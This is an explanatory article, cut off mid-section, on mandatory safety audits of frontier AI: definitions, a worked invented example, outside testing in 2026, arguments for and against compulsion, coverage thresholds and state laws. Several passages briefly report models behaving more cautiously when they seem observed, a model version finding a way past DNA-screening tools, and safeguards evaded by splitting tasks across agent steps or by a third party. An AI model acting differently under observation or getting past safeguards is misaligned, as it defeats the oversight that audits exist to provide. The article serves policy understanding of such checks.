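# Mandatory safety audits for advanced AI: common standards, new risks and global catastrophes

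## What a safety audit of an AI system is

In a safety audit of an AI system, people independent of the developer examine whether the system and the company behind it meet stated criteria for safety and security. The auditors use information that the public cannot see, and they report a conclusion. Accountants have long audited company finances, and outside examiners audit food suppliers and aircraft makers, but the practice is new in AI. Most discussion of AI audits concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from AI evaluators, universities and policy institutes, defines a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Some laws instead define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

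Under their definition, an auditor checks whether what a company says about safety and security is true, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. The second task is needed because a company can make its claims easy to verify by claiming very little. If a developer says only that it "thought about safety" before a release, an auditor can confirm the statement, but the public learns nothing.

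### Audits and their neighbours

Larkfield, an invented company, sells access to an invented frontier model called Osier. Like the large real developers, Larkfield has a safety framework, its published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, staff following such a plan typically assess what a model can do, then whether the measures against harm are good enough. A threshold usually connects the two stages. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a high-level goal.

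Larkfield's framework has a simpler rule. If Osier could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Larkfield will release it only behind a filter that blocks at least 95% of dangerous biology requests, and only after the head of safety has signed off. Six kinds of scrutiny could apply to that promise.

| Activity | What it would examine at Larkfield | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Osier's answers to hard virology questions | Osier outscores most specialists on these questions |
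| Red-teaming | Osier and its filter, under deliberate attack | These tricks get through; or, this team found none in two weeks |
| Verification | One claim: the filter stops 95% of dangerous requests | The claim is true or false on a stated set of requests |
| Certification | Larkfield's information security, against a published standard | The controls meet the standard for as long as the certificate is valid |
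| Government inspection | The records, premises and staff that the law opens to officials | Larkfield did or did not comply with the law |
| Safety audit | The tests, the filter, the signature, and the people and records behind them | Larkfield's handling of biological risk meets the criteria, or falls short in named respects |

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An audit uses both. In everyday use, "evaluation" and "audit" are often interchangeable. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, for example, describes evaluators as the professionals who audit AI systems. But a virology score alone does not show whether a system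 is safe. Auditors must also decide what score would be worrying and which safeguards would make up for it.

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* explains red-teaming as deliberately trying to make AI systems misbehave in order to expose flaws. One successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed campaign proves little, because the result depends so much on the attackers' skill and the system may be capable of worse behaviour than they find.

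Certification ends in a yes or no against a fixed standard, so a customer can rely on the certificate without reading the evidence. Some leading developers already put their ordinary corporate security through mature schemes of this kind, such as SOC 2. Outside scrutiny is much less developed for security problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An audit may end in a certificate or in a mixed verdict with a list of repairs.

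The defining feature of an inspection is legal power, so Larkfield could not decline one. Testing by a government body is therefore not always an inspection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested models before release, but the developers took part voluntarily.

### The model, the system and the organisation

An auditor at Larkfield could examine three different things. The first is Osier, the trained model. The second is the system that customers use, which adds the filter, standing instructions, tools such as web search, and monitoring for abuse. The third is Larkfield itself, including its other models, computers, security and decision-making. A correct finding about one of these can badly mislead a reader about the other two.

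Safety tests of the same AI model can give very different but equally correct results, depending on which version is tested and with which requests. In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined several configurations of an OpenAI model. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio asked the model to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. A version with neither filters nor trained refusals reliably found a known, though practically inconvenient, way past one commercial screening algorithm. The version intended for launch refused the task. After a limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards on a wider set of requests, and the model refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best performers refuse over 90%. The first result is the most relevant to the risk that the model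 is stolen or its safeguards collapse. Anyone who saw only the second would think the safeguards were stronger than the third suggests.

Brundage and colleagues call the underlying mistake an abstraction error, which means treating a part, or a simplified picture, as if it were enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways to make this error, and each could be illustrated with Larkfield.

Auditors might examine the public version of Osier, Larkfield's best-behaved system, while Larkfield's researchers work every day with a stronger internal model that has wider permissions and no filter ("portfolio blindness"). Or they might examine the right system in March, and Larkfield might loosen its filter in April because customers complain about refusals. The audit's finding would then be out of date, even though the model itself had not changed ("configuration drift").

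The next error is to judge a whole system by its parts. Osier may refuse a dangerous request in a chat, yet complete the same job inside an agent program that breaks it into innocent-looking steps. A model with alarming raw abilities may also be low-risk behind strong controls. Safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, a problem called non-compositionality. Finally, Larkfield may guard its customer interface well but its stored model weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run Osier with no filter, so the weaker boundary determines the risk. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

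Looking only at the organisation has its own trap. Larkfield's minutes could be in perfect order and its filter useless.

As a remedy, they propose making the whole company the main unit of analysis and combining evidence on models and systems, governance, and computing hardware. Hardware is included because records of who used which computers may be the only evidence of an undisclosed large training run. The argument rests on reasoning and examples rather than a track record of failed AI audits, because there have been so few AI audits. Still, each of the four errors follows from how these companies ordinarily operate, and none requires bad faith.

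### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with scoping, in which Larkfield and the auditors agree in a contract which risks and systems to examine, which criteria to apply, and how much confidence the audit should provide. The same paper proposes a four-step scale for that confidence, the AI Assurance Levels. Criteria can come from laws, international standards, industry practice or the company's own promises, but no generally accepted set is detailed enough for frontier AI. If the only criterion is Larkfield's framework, the result is a compliance audit, which can establish whether the filter stops 95% of dangerous requests but not whether 95% is enough. The auditors also need room to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

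Audits also differ in how much access auditors get. With "black-box" access, they can send Osier requests and read the answers. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and "white-box" access lets them examine its weights and architecture. Auditors may also need a version without safeguards, incident reports, decision logs and interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. Companies, however, have secrets to protect. When Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October 2026, it kept customer data,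 legally privileged material and model architecture off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

The auditors at Larkfield would gather evidence by repeating a sample of the company's own tests and running private ones that Larkfield has never seen. They would also attack the filter, check that the version of Osier they are testing is the one customers get, and ask staff whether the sign-off happened as documented. Private tests guard against a model that has learned the answers, which is why SecureBio shares one set of its tasks with nobody, but they don't guard against a model that answers differently depending on who seems to be asking. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce found that models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee, though Krywko notes that the effects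 were small on average.

Suppose the filter stops 96% of the dangerous requests in Larkfield's own test set but only 162 of the auditors' 200 new ones, or 81%, and that the head of safety signed a day after the release. The auditors then have to judge whether 81% on new requests breaks a promise of 95% that never named a test set, and whether the late signature is a slip or a sign that nobody waits for the head of safety. They can't settle either question with a score. If Larkfield had withheld the release records without good reason, the auditors should have counted that against the company, as financial auditors do.

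Larkfield then sees a draft and replies. It might show that ten of the requests that got through were harmless textbook questions, which would raise the figure to 85%. The final record should include the objection and the auditors' answer. Larkfield may properly challenge a finding with evidence like this, but not press the auditors to soften it, and evaluators write rules to separate legitimate objections from such pressure. Developers who work with SecureBio may read its reports in advance and point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to redact a result because it is unfavourable.

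The report should give the audit's scope, anything the auditors left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also says evaluators should specify the exact configuration they tested and report uncertainty, but withhold details that would help someone misuse the system. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the board and sometimes a regulator get the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor attests is fair. The report should also state the conditions under which each conclusion no longer holds, since Osier may be a different product within weeks.

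None of these steps makes Larkfield repair its filter. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 significant-risk findings from outside evaluations of frontier systems. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and tied to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, so the figure is better evidence of poor accountability than of neglect.

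### Outside testing in 2026

Brundage and colleagues judged that at the end of 2025 frontier AI auditing, in their demanding sense, did not yet exist. Most outside work was, and still is, testing what models can do in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters and hacking, and increasingly whether they tend to deceive. Most testers had only black-box access, for a few weeks at best. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio got only four business days for its work on OpenAI's Astra, though the two had agreed on five. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that 20 or more are often necessary.

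Probably only a few hundred specialists do this work full time. Many are at nonprofits such as METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Transluce. The other main group works at government institutes, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) links the institutes of nine countries and the European Union. Academics also publish evaluations, and commercial firms are entering the field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients.

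A few engagements come closer to an audit. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and read an unredacted version of a key document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The access METR received in October 2026 goes further. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of access, in which evaluators inside the company can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and question staff. They can then assess how the company operates, which earlier testing mostly did not cover. By mid-October, METR was the only evaluator with this access at Anthropic, whose other partnerships were at an early stage.

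### Compulsory, uniform, and covering which risks

Global catastrophic risks are risks of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. A proposal that every frontier developer must undergo the same audit for these risks combines three proposals: that the law should compel audits, that all auditors should work to one standard, and that they should look for these risks in particular. A country could adopt any of the three without the others.

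A law could oblige Larkfield to hire an auditor every year but let Larkfield and the auditor choose the criteria, in which case nobody could compare the audit with a rival's. AEF-1 is a common standard that no law imposes. It sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's work, such as access and disclosure of conflicts of interest, but does not specify how safe a model must be. A government could also require identical audits of every developer but limit them to the security of customer data. Larkfield might then pass every year without anyone examining Osier's knowledge of virology. Or Larkfield might invite auditors to investigate every catastrophic risk they could identify, without any law or standard requiring it.

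Even people who want broad audits must choose which risks to cover. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They exclude dangers that they cannot trace to one company's conduct, such as the gradual loss of human skills as a whole society delegates analysis to AI.

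## The argument for requiring audits, and the objections to it

Larkfield might hire auditors without being told to, and several real developers already invite outsiders in. A law that compels audits therefore needs more justification than the usefulness of auditing. Most of the arguments for such a law fit into five premises:

1. People outside a developer lack the information to judge its claims about safety.
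2. Developers do not judge their own work reliably.
3. Voluntary outside checks weaken when developers compete.
4. Outside checks find or deter enough failures to matter.
5. The cost is acceptable.

If the first two premises hold, someone independent should examine the evidence inside the company. The third explains why the law should require this, and the last two explain why the requirement is worthwhile. The evidence is good for the first premise but thin for the fourth, which is the one most of the objections concern.

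### Could publication do the job?

The cheapest alternative to an audit is to require developers to publish information. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and outsiders can learn a good deal from published data. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used these figures, without any special access, to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

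But OpenAI chose what to release and when, and it measured loss on text from its own code, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement. They also struggled to interpret it. Progress on other measures of the models' abilities had not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

In the same month METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic, this time from inside the company. Anthropic gave METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models and let them interview staff. The researchers concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed. Anthropic then redacted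 much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing the causes of the speed-up risked showing others how to go faster.

This is a good answer to the publication argument. Some of the most important evidence is dangerous or commercially costly to publish, so a sensible duty to publish would exempt it, and only someone with confidential access could check it. The drawback is that the public has to take the auditor's word for part of the reasoning.

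Legislators could also punish false statements. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Such penalties deter lies if someone can discover them, but they do little about a company that is sincerely wrong.

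### Companies as judges of their own work

Brundage and colleagues point to two ordinary causes of honest mistakes. Members of a close team may keep their doubts to themselves (groupthink), and safety staff may face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case where a company certified too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

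Developers have good arguments against mandatory audits. They know their systems better than outside auditors do, and a disaster would hurt them badly. They also publish unfavorable findings about their own models. A policy director at a safety nonprofit told Illinois legislators that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon (testimony published by the newspaper group CNHI, May 2026). That spring, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that many people saw this as responsible, but objects that the public's safety then depends on which chief executive is in charge.

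The speed-up at Anthropic is a useful test because both the company and outsiders tried to measure it. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR estimated about 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. So the company's estimate was fairly accurate, and outsiders without access had done worse.

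Interpreting the facts was harder. Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' report, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. A company that decides whether it has crossed its own threshold has an obvious reason to interpret that threshold in its own favor. This supports the premise that a developer may measure well and still be a poor judge of whether the result is acceptable, which is narrower than the second premise on the list.

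### Voluntary checks under competition

In September 2026 nearly two dozen technology executives signed an accord with President Trump that endorsed outside auditors. The accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed it but argued that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, likewise objects that developers can abandon the US government's voluntary tests at any time.

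Brundage and colleagues explain why a developer might spend too little on safety. A careful company pays for tests and repairs, while a careless one can make similar claims while spending less. If customers can't tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay the careful one more. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Competition can also strengthen safety practices. Amodei encourages new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says the companies then become much more interested in them. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks even the best current practices fall far short. Voluntary checks have also expanded in 2026, a year of intense competition, so the record doesn't show a general weakening. In May the US Center for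 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers whose models it tests, and METR gained access at Anthropic later.

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment was more variable at Meta, Mistral and xAI than at OpenAI or Anthropic, and they knew of no outside test of a Chinese system before its release. Customers can put little pressure on a developer such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not give priority to selling its systems. For the same reason, such a developer would have little incentive to respond to a milder measure that Brundage and colleagues recommend, under which governments would buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence only from audited developers. The argument for requiring audits therefore rests mainly on the companies that nobody can persuade to accept them voluntarily, and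 a national law will not reach all of those companies.

### Do outside checks prevent failures?

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Officials in the administration also distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. A government could address that second complaint by choosing different auditors. The charge of pseudoscience is more serious, because the link between test scores and real-world harm is largely unproven.

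Sacks's objection applies to some findings more than others. Another auditor can check a finding that Larkfield's filter stops 81% of new requests, or that the head of safety signed a day late. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers have found problems before release that developers then fixed. The objection is stronger against a statement that Osier is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, because that is a forecast. But Larkfield's own forecast would rest on the same kinds of test, so the objection is equally a reason to distrust developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would at least show how much the conclusions depend on the auditor.

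TechNet, an industry group, raised a related worry about an Illinois bill that requires large developers to hire outside auditors. Its representative Ninia Linero told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Republican leader in the state senate had already remarked that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, and legislators amended it to say who qualifies. Some subjectivity will remain even if legislators require qualifications and give companies a right of reply. Financial auditors use judgement all the time, and an auditor who used none could only confirm that the right documents exist.

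Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks that legal duties push companies towards treating audits as a checklist. He told Jefferson Public Radio that an organisation assessed only to satisfy the law is more likely to do the minimum, and that its assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software are often cited as a warning. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, takes nearly the opposite view and says that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Both could be right about different companies. A legal duty would raise effort at a developer that otherwise does nothing, but might lower it at one that used to welcome auditors and now has its lawyers deal with them.

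### What happened when California inspected workplaces at random

Nobody has run an experiment on compulsory AI audits, but there is good evidence on compulsory workplace safety inspections. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied inspections by California's workplace safety agency. Inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others would make the inspected ones look unusually dangerous. But the agency also chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for it.

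One study compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspected employers lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings or went out of business more often.

So an unrequested inspection can change what a company does, whatever its motives for complying. The study may understate the effect of an inspection law, because employers in the comparison group also knew that an inspector might come.

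Much of this does not apply to AI. The inspectors were officials who could penalise employers, whereas most AI proposals rely on private auditors, usually paid by the developer. Workplace inspectors also mostly check familiar hazards, such as unguarded machines, against settled rules.

Injuries are also common enough for researchers to measure a change in their rate. If ten AI developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, one would expect about one catastrophe in ten years. A 9.4% reduction would lower that number to about 0.9, and nobody could observe the difference. Researchers could at best look for effects on more frequent events, such as data thefts or filter failures. A 9.4% reduction in injuries is a good result for one visit, but the same reduction in the risk of a catastrophe may leave that risk far too high.

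### When a pass is worse than no audit

An audit could even do harm if people rely on a system more because it passed. Suppose the audit leads to the repair of a share *r* of serious flaws, and the extra trust multiplies the expected harm from the remaining flaws by *m*. Expected harm is then (1 − *r*) × *m* times what it would have been without the audit, so the audit helps only if *m* is smaller than 1/(1 − *r*). If half the flaws are repaired, the audit does more harm than good when the extra trust more than doubles the expected harm from the rest. If only a tenth are repaired, an increase of just over 11% is enough.

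Nobody knows either number for frontier AI, but there is reason to fear that *r* is low. It counts repairs rather than discoveries, and in the Belfer Center's study, companies had publicly documented a specific response to few of the findings. In the basic audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors take a company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues also note that financial auditors have never closed the gap between the assurance an audit offers and what the public thinks it offers.

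The objection is therefore strong against shallow audits that end in a simple "pass", but weaker against deep audits with detailed conclusions. Its strength also depends on the legal protection a company gets for passing. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. According to InfoCom, the law that Amodei proposes would keep companies liable for harm even if they had met all the new requirements. A developer would then still have reason to look for problems its auditors missed.

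### What audits cost, and whom the cost favours

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit, lasting a few weeks to a few months, could cost about $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit that takes months and examines company practices more broadly might cost $1 million or more, and continuous auditing might cost several million dollars a year. They call these figures loose and very uncertain.

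The Illinois bill applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that line, a basic audit would cost between 0.06% and 0.12% of annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost 0.2%. Even five basic audits a year at the highest price would cost 0.6%. But a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 6% to 12% of it on a single basic audit.

That difference is the basis for the charge that large companies support audits because the expense hurts their rivals. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes Sacks's prediction that a federal testing body of the kind Amodei favours would become "pure regulatory capture". OpenAI and Anthropic did testify in favour of the Illinois bill. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups and small AI companies, called the bill's audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, as CNHI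 reported.

The $500 million threshold exempts such firms for now, though Kudon argues that as AI grows this is "actually not that much money". Legislators could address his concern by raising the threshold over time. They would find it harder to remove an indirect burden. If hospitals and banks get used to seeing audit reports, they may demand one from every supplier, including those the law exempts.

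Delays could do more harm than the fees. Sacks calls the federal plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and says that China would win while models waited for approval. Audits don't have to delay releases, because auditors can examine a company on a regular schedule while it keeps releasing products. But auditors who work that way may find a dangerous flaw only after the public has the model, so using audits to prevent bad releases requires some delay.

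How much that waiting would help China is disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Chinese developers learn partly from American releases, so delaying those releases would give them less to learn from and might hardly change the gap. This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates of how much they learn this way, but it undermines the assumption that each month of testing shortens the American lead by a month.

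The absence of an audit law does not guarantee quick releases either. In June 2026 the US government issued an export directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton recounts that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. A developer might well prefer a predictable audit to this kind of intervention.

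On the available figures, the fees are a weak objection for large developers but a serious one for small developers, so whether the fifth premise holds depends a good deal on which developers the law covers.

### What should "all advanced AI systems" mean?

Laws and proposals use three main tests to decide which models or developers they cover: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, and what the model can do. Four invented cases show how much the results differ between these tests.

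| Case | Over 10^26 training operations | Revenue over $500 million | Within a year of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's Osier: 6 × 10^25 operations, company revenue of $4 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| A research lab's leading model: 3 × 10^26 operations, no sales | Yes | No | Yes |
| A start-up's adaptation of a leading open-weight model, revenue of $5 million | Depends on whether the original training counts | No | Yes |
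| A university's specialised model for designing viruses: 10^23 operations | No | No | No |

Compute thresholds are popular because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. A threshold of 10^26 operations once seemed to mark the frontier. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had compensated for the smaller amount of compute.

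A rule that applied model by model would therefore miss much of what one of the world's leading developers sells. The word "most" allows for exceptions, however. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. If one model above the threshold were enough to bring the whole company under audit, a threshold of 10^26 might still cover Anthropic, but it would not cover an equally efficient rival whose models all stayed just below it.

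McCandlish concludes that the threshold should be lower. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had escaped regulation because the threshold was 10^26 FLOPs. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this change would affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

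Sacks objects that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had written that a draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Applying the threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic recommends, would partly answer these objections, but the concern that the rules would cover more and more over time still has some merit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes from its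 own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

Sacks and McCandlish describe opposite problems with a fixed threshold. It covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, while capable models increasingly fall below it as training methods improve. Raising the threshold to exclude ordinary models would also exclude more of the capable ones, and lowering it would have the opposite effect.

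A revenue threshold is easier to verify and protects small firms, but revenue has little to do with danger. The research lab in the table could have the most capable model in the world and no sales. Efficient training also makes it more plausible that a small company will produce a dangerous model, and such a company could do as much harm as a large one. A revenue exemption makes sense for ordinary start-ups, but a firm with a model as capable as Osier should not get it. Such a firm may need a cheaper audit or help paying for one.

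Capability is the most relevant criterion for requiring an audit, but also the most awkward to apply. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale that can compare models even if they never took the same tests. A law could set its threshold on such a scale relative to the best current model, so that the threshold would rise as the best model improved. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires an audit, and a developer that wants to avoid an audit has a reason to test the model badly. General scores also don't capture narrow dangers, such as the university's virus model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover these.

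Regulators should use the tests in sequence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper, recommends compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and says regulators should update it and combine it with other measures. It treats notification and model evaluations as the next steps. Crossing a low compute threshold would then trigger only a notice to the regulator and a standard set of evaluations, at little cost to a small developer. An audit would follow if the results put the model near the frontier or revealed a dangerous ability. On this reading, "all advanced AI systems" covers every developer with at least one such model, whatever its revenue, and includes models used only in-house.

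Mandatory audits are hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Brundage and colleagues mostly leave these models out. Auditors can examine the weights without asking permission, but people who run the model themselves can do so without the filters and monitoring that would be a large part of an audit at Larkfield. The developer also cannot recall the model after release, so only an audit before release can prevent harm. That audit has to consider the most dangerous version that a skilled outsider could make from the model.

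Kudon also fears that the rules will cover small companies that merely build on open models. Brundage and colleagues would count a company as a developer only if it trains models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do. A start-up that teaches an open model to answer customers' questions about insurance would therefore be exempt, but one that trains the same model to find flaws in software could count as a developer.

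## What laws and agreements require so far

Governments have five ways to bind a developer like Larkfield, given here from least to most demanding. They can make it publish its safety plan, or get it to pledge that it will accept auditors. They can require an audit against its own plan and the statute, or against a public standard that it did not write. Finally, they can forbid it to release a model until someone has approved it. The pledge has no legal force, unlike the duty to publish.

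| Regime | Place on the scale | Whom it binds, and from when | What outsiders must check | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a plan | Large developers, January 2026 | Nothing | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a plan | Large developers, January 2027 | Nothing | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Pledge | Nobody in law; executives signed in September 2026 | Nothing that a court could enforce | None |
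| Illinois, SB 315 | Audit against the company's plan and the statute | Large developers, with audits from January 2028 | Whether the developer follows its framework and the rules around it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Between a company's plan and a public standard | Developers of models with "systemic risk", August 2025 | The model's most serious risks, with exceptions, if the developer has signed the code | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

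In the three American states, a large developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties.

### Plans that nobody outside has to check

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly to which models the bill covered rather than to the audits. He argued that a law aimed only at the biggest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

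According to the news organisation CalMatters, Newsom then turned to a group of experts, who concluded in June 2025 that the industry needed evaluation by independent outsiders. The next bill, SB 53, at first included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

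California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law's text, the legislature made this compulsory because not all of the major developers reported consistently or fully enough in the frameworks they already published voluntarily (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty (Governor of California, 2025). Developers have 15 days under SB 53 to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

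If California's SB 53 covered Larkfield, the company would have to publish its 95% rule and follow it. But the state doesn't send anyone to test the filter, so it would learn of a failure only if an employee or Larkfield itself reported it, or if something went badly wrong.

New York's amended RAISE Act works in much the same way. According to the law firm Cooley, the act also requires large developers to register with the state, name responsible contacts and help pay for the regulator, but neither New York nor California requires an audit of whether developers comply.

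### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is not legally binding, so a signatory that never hires an auditor breaks no law and owes no fine. The accord endorses outside auditors but leaves most details of the audit undecided. An audit could mean spending two weeks attacking a filter or working inside the company, as METR's staff do at Anthropic.

State law could give a company's White House promise some legal force. Illinois will require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company that copies its promise into its framework would be legally bound by it, because Illinois, like California, makes it a violation for a developer not to follow its own framework. A cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving the promise out or wording it loosely.

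Illinois will also ban frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company would break this rule if it claimed to have passed an audit that never took place, but not if it simply changed its mind about hiring auditors.

### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

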